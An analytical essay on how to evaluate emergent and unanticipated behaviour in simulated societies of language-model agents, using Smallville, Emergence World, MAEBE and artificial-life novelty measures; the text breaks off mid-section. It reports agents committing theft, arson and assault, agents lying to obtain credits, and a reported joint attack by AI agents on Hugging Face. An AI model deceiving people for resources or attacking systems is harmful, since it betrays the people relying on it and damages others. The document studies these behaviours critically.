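# Measuring emergent and unanticipated behaviour in simulations of many language-model agents

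## Simulated societies of language-model agents and how they are usually scored

A multi-agent simulation is a program in which several agents act in a shared environment over many steps. Since 2023, many of these programs have used a large language model to choose what each agent does, and the agents exchange messages in ordinary language. Some researchers build these simulations to test theories about human societies. Others want to know what AI systems do when many of them share an environment for a long time. Both groups are interested in the population as a whole, but most methods of grading AI systems are suited to a single system with a single job, and check at the end whether it did the job.

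### What happens in one step

A language model turns text into text and keeps no record between calls. Programmers therefore wrap it in code that writes the prompt, processes the answer, stores what the model will need next time and calls the model again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. With a harness, the model becomes an agent, which repeatedly receives a description of its situation and chooses an action or message.

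The best-known example is Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents described in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). A server records every agent's location and current activity, and sends each agent whatever is within a set visual range. In one example, the agent playing John Lin receives the observation that his son Eddy is out for a short walk. The harness searches John's stored memories and finds that Eddy is composing music for a class and likes to walk while thinking about it. It combines this information with a summary of John's character and prompts the model to decide whether John should react. The model responds that John could ask about the composition. The harness then rewrites John's plan from that moment on and generates the conversation line by line. Actions also change the state of objects. When an agent makes an espresso, the café's coffee machine changes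 from "off" to "brewing coffee".

*Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian et al., 2025), a framework for building such simulations, expresses the same cycle in symbols. At time $t$ the world has a state $S_t^E$, from which the program derives an observation for each agent $i$, $O_t^i = f(S_t^E, i)$. The agent also has a memory $S_t^i$ and a configuration $C^i$, such as a persona. The agent's policy is the rule by which the model uses the observation, memory and configuration to give each possible action a probability. The agent's action $A_t^i$ is a random draw from those probabilities, so the agent may act differently if the same step is run again. The program collects everyone's actions $\mathbf{A}_t$ and computes the next state of the world, $S_{t+1}^E = T(S_t^E, \mathbf{A}_t)$. Agents never call each other directly. A message goes to the environment, which places it in the recipient's next observation,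 so anything one agent does to another can leave a record. Agents can look things up with tools within a step, without advancing $t$.

### Teams with a job and worlds without one

Researchers use the same machinery for very different studies. MetaGPT simulates a software company in which a product manager agent writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, and engineers and a tester write and test the code. Its designers judge the team by whether the software works. In an open-ended world, the agents have a place to live and perhaps a biography, but the population has no overall goal, and researchers study what social structure forms. Van Duijn and colleagues liken the analysis of such worlds more to ethnography than to benchmarking.

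They also treat the difference as one of degree, and Smallville supports that view. It had no collective task, but Park and colleagues wrote a one-paragraph biography for every agent, including its occupation and relationships, and gave one agent the wish to throw a Valentine's Day party. For any such world, it is fair to ask how much of a later pattern was already in the biographies.

### From hand-written rules to language models

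Artificial societies are much older than language models. Thomas Schelling modelled segregation in 1969, and Robert Axelrod showed in 1986 that norms can arise among self-interested agents. Luc Steels's naming game of 1995 produced a shared vocabulary through pairwise exchanges, with no central coordinator. In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published *Growing Artificial Societies*, the source of the Sugarscape family of models. The agents in this work followed hand-written rules and had no knowledge beyond what their programmers had given them.

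Language models enter a simulation having already learned a great deal in training. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) repeats the naming game with them, and the populations do converge on a shared name. But when the options were Q and M, they settled on M in all 40 runs, whereas with F and J they settled on F in 24 of 40. With the whole alphabet available, agents favoured "A" before interacting, and the group settled on "A". The agreement comes from interaction, but some of what the agents agree on seems to come from the model. Van Duijn and colleagues raise the same concern about Project Sid, a 2024 simulation of up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, where agents became farmers, miners and guards and followed rules on taxation. The training data of any language model probably describe such roles many times.

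Simulations grew quickly after Smallville, whose two simulated days cost thousands of dollars and took several real days to compute. OASIS, a 2024 simulator of social media, supports up to a million agents, partly by not calling a language model for every action. AgentSociety (2025) put more than 10,000 agents into a city where they travel, work and spend money. Other projects have covered longer periods instead. Project Sid's run lasted four hours of real time, compared with 15 days for the study in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). Agentopia's schedule extends to weekly diaries and yearly revisions of each agent's profile, according to *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026).

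### What researchers record and score

A task score measures how far a system got towards a goal set before the run. Smallville had no such goal, so Park and colleagues had to score something else, which they did in two separate parts.

The larger part of the evaluation tested believability. In it, 100 people ranked interview answers from five versions of the same character: the full agent, three agents with parts of their memory switched off, and a human worker writing in the agent's voice. Each version then received a rating based on its rankings, much like a chess rating. The full agent scored 29.89, the human worker 22.95 and the agent without any memory 21.21. The test is careful, but it rates agents one at a time, so a simulated town could do well even if its residents did nothing interesting as a community.

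The group itself entered through three quantities that the researchers had chosen because they expected them to move: how far news spread, how many agents came to know each other, and how many turned up at the party. Each of these is a macro variable, a quantity that describes the whole group at one moment. The second has an exact definition. Draw a line between any two agents who know of each other; the density of the network is

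$$\eta = \frac{2|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of agents and $|E|$ the number of lines. Twenty-five agents make 300 possible pairs. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74 in two simulated days, so roughly 50 acquainted pairs became about 222.

These numbers come from interviews with the agents, and language models make things up. Park and colleagues could check the answers against a trace, which is a full record of every observation, message and action in a run. For each agent that said it knew about the party, they looked for the conversation in which it had heard the news. Of 453 answers about knowing other agents, six were invented. Later platforms keep more detailed traces. Akkil and colleagues, for example, log every vote, memory entry and tool call.

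People can read the trace of 25 agents over two days, but not the traces of thousands of agents over weeks, so researchers use a model judge, a language model that labels or scores traces in place of a human rater. A count of norm violations in a simulated town would depend partly on which model did the counting, because models differ in how well they detect violations. In a 2024 test that van Duijn and colleagues describe, two language models checked 80 household stories for violations of ten norms. GPT-4 could do it, and Mistral did noticeably worse.

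### Emergence in a group and "emergent abilities" in a model

In a simulation, emergent behaviour is a pattern of the whole group that arises from interaction and that nobody wrote into any single agent's instructions. A 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues used "emergent" differently, for abilities that small language models lack, large ones have, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. A common example is three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Part of that jump may come from the scoring, since a later study found that some of these abilities improve smoothly under a more continuous measure of success, though other researchers doubt that this holds in general. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists further definitions, including one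 that equates emergent abilities with learning from examples in the prompt.

None of this involves a group. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to the usage for a deeper reason. In the study of complex systems, they argue, emergence means that a new, shorter description can predict what a system will do while ignoring most of its parts. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from pressure and mass without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense does not require a sudden jump. Besides the shorter description, they also want an account of the local mechanism behind it.

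Most simulation studies do not meet that standard. Smallville's network density is a macro variable, but nobody has shown that it predicts what the town does next. A termite colony comes closer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that it makes little sense to attribute the goal of building a mound to one termite, but that this goal may predict the colony's behaviour very well. The report distinguishes emergence at this collective level from skills that individual agents learn around other agents, such as tool use, which other authors also call emergent.

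### Emergent is not the same as unanticipated

Unanticipated behaviour is behaviour that the people running the simulation did not predict, or define a measure for, before the run. Unanticipated behaviour and emergence can each occur without the other.

The spread of news about the Valentine's party was both emergent and expected. At the start, only the agent playing the host, Isabella Rodriguez, had the party in its memory. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, although nobody had instructed the others to pass it on. Park and colleagues expected news to travel and designed an interview question to count the agents who had heard. Isabella's own preparations, which included inviting guests and gathering materials the day before the party, were expected but not emergent, because the researchers had given her agent the plan.

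Unexpected behaviour can come from a single agent. In Smallville, the college dormitory had a bathroom for one person, and some agents walked in while it was occupied. The name "dorm bathroom" suggests a room for several people, since most dormitory bathrooms are shared. Several agents made this mistake, but each could have made it alone, and Park and colleagues suggest that renaming the room would probably fix it. Van Duijn and colleagues give an example of unplanned group behaviour from AgentVerse, a 2023 system in which teams of agents with expert roles solve problems in rounds. Agents offered to help their peers, conformed when others criticised them, and showed some destructive behaviour.

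Other cases are harder to classify. For example, some Smallville agents started having lunch at the bar, which the designers had intended for later in the day. This looks like a small emergent custom if the agents heard about the bar from one another, but it is a coincidence of individual choices if each found it while walking around. We could tell which happened only from the trace.

An older proposal makes surprise part of the definition of emergence. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère worried in the late 1990s that researchers were using "emergence" for anything striking, and offered a test with three conditions. A designer specifies local interactions in one language; an observer describes global behaviour in another; and the link between the two surprises the observer because it is not obvious. A robot that follows walls fails the test, because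 anyone who knows that it seeks walls and avoids obstacles can work out that it will follow them. Their own example of simulated birds, which flock by three simple steering rules, shows a problem with the test. They count the flocking as a clear case of emergence when it first appeared in 1987, but concede that it might no longer pass because computer graphics had made it familiar, even though the rules and the flock had not changed. Treating emergence and surprise as separate properties avoids this problem. They also remark, usefully for measuring surprise, that a researcher who understands emergence as deviation from a model would want to document her expectations before the run.

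### The case against task scores, and a list of replacements

In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (October 2025), Chen, Badshah and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks often put task performance ahead of the system's emergent properties, and that evaluation should also reward the discovery of behaviour nobody anticipated. They also call unpredictability a feature to embrace. Unpredictability seems to me too easy a standard to meet, since agents acting at random would also be unpredictable.

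The narrower complaint about benchmarks is sound, but Chen and colleagues give little support for it. They cite only two works, one on simulating crises in public administration and one on using conversational AI to design simulation models, and neither is an obvious place to look for a survey of benchmarks. The benchmarks themselves are better evidence. Akkil and colleagues review five prominent ones, including WebArena and SWE-bench, and all five test a single agent on a short, bounded task. There are also benchmarks for groups, such as MAgIC, which van Duijn and colleagues describe. In MAgIC, models play social deduction games and public goods games and are scored on seven capabilities, including coordination and deception. But those scores measure the model being tested and provide little information about how a population of agents develops.

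In an appendix, Chen and colleagues propose five families of measures to complement task scores. The right-hand column below lists what a researcher must still decide before computing them.

| Family | Measures | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration capacity | Number of distinct states or items found; share of the environment's features covered; Shannon entropy | What counts as a distinct state; what the entropy is taken over |
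| Adaptation and learning | Improvement in task success over time; how often strategies change when the environment shifts | How to tell one strategy from another |
| Emergent innovation | Rate at which novel behaviours appear; diversity of norms or artefacts | Novel compared with what; how to identify a norm |
| Societal stability and alignment | Resilience to disturbances; agreement with externally defined social values | Which disturbance, which quantity has to recover, whose values |
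| Memory and consistency | Consistency over time; fidelity of memory over many rounds | Which statements to compare with which events |

Only Shannon entropy comes with a formula, $H = -\sum p(x) \log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the share of cases that fall into category $x$. If agents divide their time equally among four places, the entropy is 2 bits (taking logarithms to base 2); if they never leave one place, it is zero. The appendix does not specify what the categories are, and the choice can change the result. Agents that wander all over town while repeating one conversation would have high entropy across places but low entropy across topics.

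Most of the other entries name something worth measuring but include no procedure for measuring it. One of them, improvement in task success, is a task score tracked over time. The main text of the paper includes a call for ways to evaluate diversity, resilience, long-term innovation and the quality of coordination, but the appendix has no measure of coordination.

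## Why a task score misses what the group does

A task score can miss what a group does for four separate reasons. Groups that work in very different ways can earn the same score. A scoring rule written before the run leaves out unanticipated outcomes. Results for one agent may not hold for several agents together. Some effects may take days or weeks to appear, but most tests end within hours. The evidence is much stronger for some of these reasons than for others, and the remedies differ, though critics of benchmarks tend to present them as one complaint.

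Much of the recent evidence comes from Emergence World, the 15-day study of May 2026.

### Five worlds with the same rules

Emergence AI, a New York company, built Emergence World, a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, which are actions an agent can call by name. Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town with ten agents in each. The copies had the same characters, roles, rules, starting resources, tools, and schedule of weather and news, and differed only in their language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini each ran all ten agents in a separate copy. The fifth copy had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents.

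The town had no collective goal, but agents had to make some effort to stay alive. Their energy fell constantly, and recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by pitching its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. An agent died if its energy reached zero or if the others voted to remove it. Agents could also propose laws at the town hall, which needed 70% approval to pass.

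In the table below, a crime is a successful punch, theft or act of arson. The totals come from the company's own post about the study, also by Akkil and colleagues. To count lies, the researchers used a model to check every logged action for possible deception, then compared the actions it flagged with the records of credits, votes and proposals. In the most common lie, an agent asked for help and said it had no credits left when it still had some.

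| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | Verified lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | Many votes, about 55% in favour | 12 |
| Grok | 0 of 10, within about four days | 183 | A few proposals before the population died | 4 |
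| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, within seven days | 2 | No votes | 0 |

These figures come from a company's study of its own platform, and from one representative run per world. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found the same broad outcome each time, but they do not report how much the numbers varied. In the mixed world, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown by agent, so the total could have changed severalfold if those two had behaved differently.

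The two published accounts also differ. The post reports 352 crimes in the mixed world, while the paper reports 237. Civic participation is highest in Claude's world according to the post, but in the mixed world according to the paper. Euronews (2026) and the paper's description of the set-up both state that the rules forbade deception, but the paper later defines these lies as acts that break no explicit rule.

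The agents also did not have to invent their crimes, because punching, stealing and arson were named tools. The tool descriptions warned that the acts were criminal, but the one for arson said to use it "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like an instruction for playing a role. The system prompt listed punching among the ways to restore an agent's influence, though it added that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's instructions recommended "physical confrontations". Every world had the same prompts and tools, so none of this explains why one world had 683 crimes and another had none. But the crimes are poor evidence of unanticipated behaviour because the simulation's design supplied them, which is a common problem in simulation research.

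Akkil and colleagues present the results as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models. Outsiders who run agent societies are similarly modest about their own projects in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), though they did not assess Emergence World. Adam Binksmith co-founded AI Digest, the non-profit behind AI Village, where 15 agents work together on open-ended projects. He likens the village to an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study, and says it is not a controlled experiment. James He, a behavioural scientist whose company simulates human groups, points out that language models learned from the internet, where people interact very differently than in person. The company therefore relies more on trends across the group than on individual exchanges.

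### Different groups, same score

A score reduces a trace to one number, so many different traces can get the same score. Two players in a cooking game can deliver the same number of dishes whether they share the work or one of them does it all. This is a problem only if the traces differ in a way that matters.

In Emergence World, groups with the same score behaved very differently. The number of survivors is a reasonable score for each world, since the prompt includes a warning in capital letters that an agent will die if it runs out of energy. The Claude and Gemini worlds both get full marks, but the Claude agents committed no crimes and added 32 articles to their constitution, while the Gemini agents committed 683 crimes, and the total was still rising when the run ended. The Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds both get zero. The Grok population died out amid punching, theft and arson, while the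 GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed one another but failed to take the actions that would have kept them alive. Saving those two populations would require quite different remedies.

Counting crimes as well would separate the Claude and Gemini worlds, but a crime count has the same weakness as a task score. The Gemini world had 683 crimes over 15 days and the Grok world had 183 over four days. Gemini's total is almost four times as high, though both worlds averaged about 46 crimes a day. Neither the total nor the daily rate shows that one population survived intact and the other died.

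A count of zero can mislead too. Fortune (2026) described Claude's world as "a largely stable democratic society with zero crime". The crime count is accurate, but the same world had the most verified lies. The count of lies can also mislead, because a false plea sent to five neighbours counts as five. The judge flagged 29 messages in Claude's world, which amount to about six episodes. Eleven of those messages came from declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would respond.

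The 98% approval rate is also ambiguous. Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, and the agents' instructions told them not to vote for everything. But the proposer's vote counted automatically, and a proposal passed as soon as it reached 70%, which took only six more votes. The 332 votes average 5.7 per proposal, so voting may often have ended before the last three agents voted, in which case some dissent was never recorded.

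Akkil and colleagues respond to these problems by reporting eleven indicators separately, including how much of the town the agents explored and how evenly they shared credits. This works much better than any single number, but their verbal labels for each world work less well. They label the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance", a category that by their own definition requires an intact population, even though all ten agents had died. Their definition of "collapse", the loss of more than half the agents, fits both that world and the mixed world.

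### Outcomes outside the rule

Adding indicators helps only with differences that somebody thought to count. In the mixed world, the agents passed a proposal to create a new resident called Lux. The town hall administrator, a language model that carries out successful proposals, marked this one as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing for Lux anyway. They adopted a welcome protocol, passed an act on preserving the town's founding history and published a letter to the newcomer.

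All this counts as zero on the indicator for population growth. The audit of false statements lists Lux as a fabricated agent, which seems harsh if whoever mentioned Lux was relying on the administrator's record. A reader would not guess from either entry that a group had organised itself around a resident who did not exist. Similarly, the company's post describes how the agent Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In a count of survivors, this is one death, the same as if Mira had run out of energy.

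*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) asked groups of agents to rate their agreement with statements about moral questions on a scale from 1 to 7. In some test runs, groups of Llama agents refused to answer and chose a topic of their own, such as renewable energy. The scale could not record this behaviour, and the study's procedure was to discard off-topic replies as invalid. It also discarded replies, which Llama often gave, that the group had agreed and needed no further discussion, even though the study was partly meant to examine agreement within groups.

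The same gap can matter outside simulated towns. According to PBS, independent research groups found that hundreds of OpenAI agents had acted together to attack the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI said they had behaved in "unexpected" ways. A score that records only whether each agent finished its own task would not show a joint attack.

Many of the unforeseen outcomes that a task score misses do not matter for the purpose at hand. A company that wants working software can reasonably ignore what its agents chatted about while producing it. Researchers can also write broader scoring rules, for example by asking a judge at the end of a run whether anything harmful happened. That would catch more, but judges would interpret "harmful" differently, which would make the score less precise. The omissions matter most when the person reading the score would have wanted to know about them.

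### From one agent to a group

Erisken and colleagues asked whether a group's moral judgements can be predicted from those of its members. They used six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, and the Greatest Good Benchmark, a set of 90 statements about utilitarian dilemmas. Some statements concern harm for a greater good, such as causing extreme pain in an experiment that will lead to a painkiller for millions. Others concern impartial generosity, such as sharing food equally with a stranger when supplies are short.

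Each model first answered every question 12 times alone. Then groups of six agents discussed each question in a shared chat, speaking in turn for four rounds. The average of their final answers became the group's answer. Some groups had six copies of one model, and others had one agent from each model.

The isolated models received the same prompt as the groups, including the statement that they belonged to a group, so the prompt's wording cannot explain the difference in answers. The researchers also compared the isolated models with the first speakers in each group, who had nobody to react to yet, and found no meaningful difference. Any difference between the groups and the individuals must therefore have arisen during the discussion.

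For groups of identical agents, the differences were mostly small. The researchers made 12 comparisons, two for each model, because they also tested a version of the questions with both the statement and the answer scale reversed. Six comparisons showed a clear statistical difference and a seventh was borderline, although the text of the paper speaks of two thirds. The test that they used, the Mann–Whitney test, produces a number $U$ that has a simple interpretation. With $n_1$ answers from isolated models and $n_2$ from groups,

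$$\frac{U}{n_1 n_2}$$

is the chance that a random answer from one set is higher than a random answer from the other, with ties counted as half. If there is no difference, it is 50%. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, the published numbers give between 47% and 58%. The exception is Llama on the reversed questions, at 71%. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the test treats all the final answers as independent, when six agents in one chat had been influencing each other for four rounds.

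Mixed groups moved further. Comparing a mixed group with its members' pooled individual answers gives 76% on the questions about harm, but 50%, meaning no difference, on the reversed questions. The largest group effect in the study therefore depends on how the question is phrased.

Erisken and colleagues conclude that group behaviour is "not directly predictable" from individual behaviour. However, they tested whether the two differ, and a difference can still be predictable. For instance, they noticed that groups of some models gave more answers at the extreme ends of the scale than the same models did alone. If that pattern is regular, a researcher could learn it and correct for it. The study does show that it is unsafe to assume a group will answer like its members, and that the error is sometimes large.

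The paper also offers peer pressure as an explanation. A model judge read the agents' one-sentence reasons and labelled those in which an agent changed its position because of what others thought. The label applied to 62.8% of the relevant responses from groups of Claude agents and 42.7% from Llama, but only 4.3% from DeepSeek and 0.2% from Gemini. In another set-up, a supervisor talked to each agent separately and summarised the others' views. When the researchers told the supervisor to push agents away from their first answers, the share rose from 28.5% to 43.9%.

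The researchers built in some of this conformity. They invited agents in the prompt to change their answer if someone else had a stronger reason, and chose the wording so that most groups would agree by the fourth round. The differences between models are more informative, since all the models had the same prompt. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza found that agents tended towards consensus even without such an instruction. Across hundreds of debates between agents with different personas, the average similarity in meaning between their positions was above 0.88. How strongly this indicates consensus depends on how similar two independent statements on the same topic would be.

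Emergence World compares models that live among copies of themselves with the same models living alongside other models. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own world and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the restraining influence of law-abiding neighbours. But Grok played all ten characters in its own world, including the conflict mediator, whose job was to provoke people. In the mixed world it played only three characters, and the mediator was not one of them. A fairer test would compare the same three characters in both worlds.

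Kade, the risk researcher, allows a closer comparison because it ran on Claude in both worlds. In Claude's world, Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions. In the mixed world, its only violations in 4,122 actions were one threat against Flora and two thefts from it, all after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, and their post describes Claude agents as having "adopted coercive tactics" from their neighbours. Three acts by one agent against a neighbour that had repeatedly burned down its home are weak evidence for that conclusion, and provocation seems the simpler explanation. Still, a test of Claude on its own, or among other Claude agents, would not have included an agent that behaved like Flora.

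Akkil says in Shaastra that behaviour spreads from agent to agent, so that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. This should be easy to check in the logs, but Akkil gives no figures.

### Effects that take days or weeks

In the log of the Grok world, the first punch came within hours of the start. Within another hour or so, Flora had stolen credits from the conflict mediator, and by the end of the first day five agents had committed violations. This timing is evidence against the Emergence World researchers' explanation, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the models committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

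The five worlds had separated within the first week, and Akkil and colleagues say that the final labels were "essentially fixed by then". They welcome this because operators might be able to spot a failing population early. But it also weakens the claim that researchers need weeks of observation, since a seven-day run would have produced most of the main results.

Some behaviours appeared only later. In Claude's world, all 29 of the judge's deception flags came from the tenth date in the log onwards, so a one-week study would have reported no crime or deception. Kade's thefts happened on day 10. On day 12 Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed world, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, with four predictions and their probabilities. Lovely also built a brick monument to agents who had died.

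Akkil and colleagues regard Lovely's work as the kind of constructive behaviour that short tests miss. The work is striking, but Lovely was instructed to be the city's memory and create rituals, and the shared prompt described science as the town's richest calling. It may also have appeared late simply because an agent cannot commemorate the dead until somebody has died. In the mixed world, crime climbed steeply and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to saturation or growing restraint. But according to the company's post, seven of the ten agents died, so crime may have levelled off because fewer agents were left to commit it.

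An event on day 10 does not prove that anything built up over the ten days. If an agent has a constant one-in-ten chance of doing something each day, it will first do it on day 10 on average, and ten separate one-day runs would be just as likely to catch it as one ten-day run. To show that duration itself matters, researchers would need to find in several runs that the chance rises as the run goes on. The sudden start of lying in Claude's world is suggestive, but it is only a handful of episodes in a single run.

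Task scores can also be used for long runs. *UltraHorizon*, by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, is a benchmark for very long tasks in which the agent cannot see all the relevant information. If the problem is that tests are too short, longer tests are a good solution.

### What task scores do well

One advantage of task scores is that people can compare them. Two laboratories that run the same software test on the same program should get the same result, whereas Emergence AI has published two different crime totals for one of the worlds in Emergence World. Judgements about open-ended behaviour are even harder to reproduce. The model judge flagged 28 statements in the mixed world as lies, but only 12 held up when checked against the records. Some of the others were true complaints about thefts and fires.

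Task scores also take little time and money to collect. A test that takes minutes can be repeated hundreds of times, which shows how much the result varies by chance. Each world in Akkil and colleagues' study took 15 days, and they chose smaller models to keep costs down.

A task score often measures something close to what users want. Someone who uses a team of agents to fix a program cares mainly whether the program works. Akkil and colleagues accept that ordinary benchmarks "remain necessary", and in their post they call them "good at what they measure".

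A defender of task scores can answer much of the criticism. When different groups get the same score, researchers can add a second score. When results for one agent do not transfer to a group, they can test the group itself. MAEBE did this, and it could detect the effect of discussion because it gave individuals and groups the same fixed questions and scored them on the same scale. When effects take time to appear, researchers can set longer tasks.

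The defence does not extend to outcomes that nobody foresaw. Akkil and colleagues could report the lies in Claude's world because they had decided to look for lies. An operator who had asked only for survival and no crime would have seen a perfect score, but would presumably have wanted to know that some of the agents were begging for money they did not need.

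## Measuring novelty and whether it accumulates

Novelty is how far a behaviour or product differs from the repertoire, which is the record of what the same run has already produced. The same act can be novel on the first day and routine on the tenth. In Claude's world, the first false plea for credits was novel, and later ones were less so. Novelty does not depend on whether the researchers expected the act or whether people have been doing it for thousands of years. It therefore differs from unanticipated behaviour, which depends on what the researchers predicted. It also differs from diversity, which is how varied a population is at one time or how much repeated runs differ.

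Most new behaviours have no lasting effect, so researchers studying whether a simulated society is developing have to measure both whether new behaviours appear and whether later agents keep and build on them. Artificial-life researchers, who build lifelike systems in software, worked on both problems long before language models. Two of their measures are still the main templates for newer ones, and they treat random noise in opposite ways.

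### Distance from what came before

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced the best-known novelty score as part of novelty search, a way of evolving robot controllers and other programs. An evolutionary algorithm normally keeps the candidates that come closest to a goal and makes altered copies of them, but novelty search keeps those whose behaviour is least like anything seen so far. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains the reason for selecting this way. A designer has to know the intermediate steps in advance to write a good scoring rule for an ambitious goal, and the more ambitious the goal, the less likely that is.

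To compute the score, a researcher first describes each behaviour $x$ as a list of numbers, $\varphi(x)$. In the version in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), the novelty of $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours,

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}\big(\varphi(x), \varphi(v_i)\big),$$

where the neighbours $v_i$ come from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates.

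Suppose a researcher describes an agent's day by its hours of talk and hours of work, and the archive holds three days: (2, 6), (2, 7) and (3, 6). Let $k = 2$, so that a new day's score is its mean distance from its two nearest neighbours in the archive. A day of (3, 7) is at distance 1 from both and scores 1. Against the same three days, a day of (6, 10) is at distance 5 from both and scores 5. Once that day has joined the archive, a second day of (6, 10) has neighbours at distances 0 and 5, and scores 2.5. If the second day also joins, a third scores 0 because its two nearest neighbours are identical to it.

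Small choices in the formula can change the result a lot. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that Lehman and Stanley's own version used squared distances. With squared distances, the ordinary day in the example still scores 1, but the unusual one scores 25. Researchers also fill the archive differently, some with the most novel candidates and others with random ones, so two teams could give the same behaviour different scores.

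The choice of description matters most. An agent that spent its three hours of talk founding a religion would still score 1, because the two numbers leave out what it talked about. *Agent Spaces* argues that the subjectivity of this choice compromises the aims of novelty search, and *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* calls the description of behaviours the most challenging part of the method. Adding more numbers creates a different problem, because almost every behaviour is far from every other when the description is detailed enough. The same paper says that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and a town where agents can write anything they like has very few restrictions.

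### Novelty that lasts

Packard and Bedau (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, use "open-ended evolution" to mean the creative production of ongoing novelty, with life on Earth as the standard example. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that the field has not reached full consensus on a definition. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, separates three kinds of open-endedness. Roughly, a system can keep finding new things within a fixed space of possibilities (exploratory), enlarge that space (expansive), or add kinds of thing that the old space could not include (transformational).

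In 1998 Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed three statistics for classifying evolving systems. Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* explains them and applies them to Ecolab, a simulated ecology of competing species. The first statistic is diversity, which here means the number of species present.

The second is mean cumulative activity, which measures how much better species have done than they would by chance. To estimate the effect of chance, the researcher runs a neutral shadow, a copy of the model without natural selection. In Ecolab, Standish applies each round of population changes to the real species, then shuffles the same changes at random among the shadow species. Whenever a real species has a larger population than its shadow, he adds the difference to its activity. A species with populations of 80, 120 and 100 in three successive rounds, and a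 shadow of 70, 90 and 110, collects 10 + 30 + 0 = 40. The statistic is the average of these totals over all species.

The third measure, new activity, is the number of species that cross a threshold, divided by diversity. The shadow also sets the threshold, which was 50 individuals in Ecolab because species with between 10 and 50 individuals were about equally common with and without selection. The shadow is an early example of a null model, meaning data that show what value a measure would have if the claimed effect were absent.

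| Class | Diversity | Mean cumulative activity | New activity | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bounded | Zero | Zero | No evolutionary activity |
| 2 | Bounded | Unbounded | None | Unbounded but uncreative |
| 3 | Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Creative within limits |
| 4 | Unbounded | Positive | Positive | Unbounded and creative |

Standish varied the mutation rate in Ecolab. When the rate was very low, Ecolab lost its unviable species and settled down, and the survivors accumulated activity while no new species appeared, which is class 2. When the rate was high, species came and went too quickly to accumulate any activity, which is class 1. (The paper's abstract swaps these two labels, but the definitions match the labels used here.) Class 3 appeared at intermediate rates.

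The high-mutation ecology constantly produces new species, so a distance score could stay high throughout. But the ecology's activity is near zero because none of the new species lasts. This difference is the main reason to measure persistence as well as novelty.

Bedau found class 4 behaviour in the fossil record since the Cambrian, but in none of the artificial systems tested by then. However, a good deal of the growth in fossil diversity may be due to geography. Standish estimates that splitting one supercontinent into six equal pieces would by itself support about 3.5 times as many species, because isolated regions hold different ones.

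These statistics also require distinct items to count. Ecolab's species are clearly separate, but it is much harder to decide whether two differently worded warnings are one idea or two.

### A world where the writing outlives the writers

TerraLingua, a simulated world from March 2026, was designed to study this kind of accumulation in language-model agents. *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (Cognizant AI Lab, 2026) contrasts it with Smallville, where no agents died and there were no generations to pass anything on.

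The world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and an agent that walks off one side comes back on the other. Each run starts with 20 agents, all driven by the same open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. An agent starts with 50 units of energy, loses one at every step and gains more by walking onto food. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. It can use 50 units to produce a child, which inherits its personality traits with small random changes.

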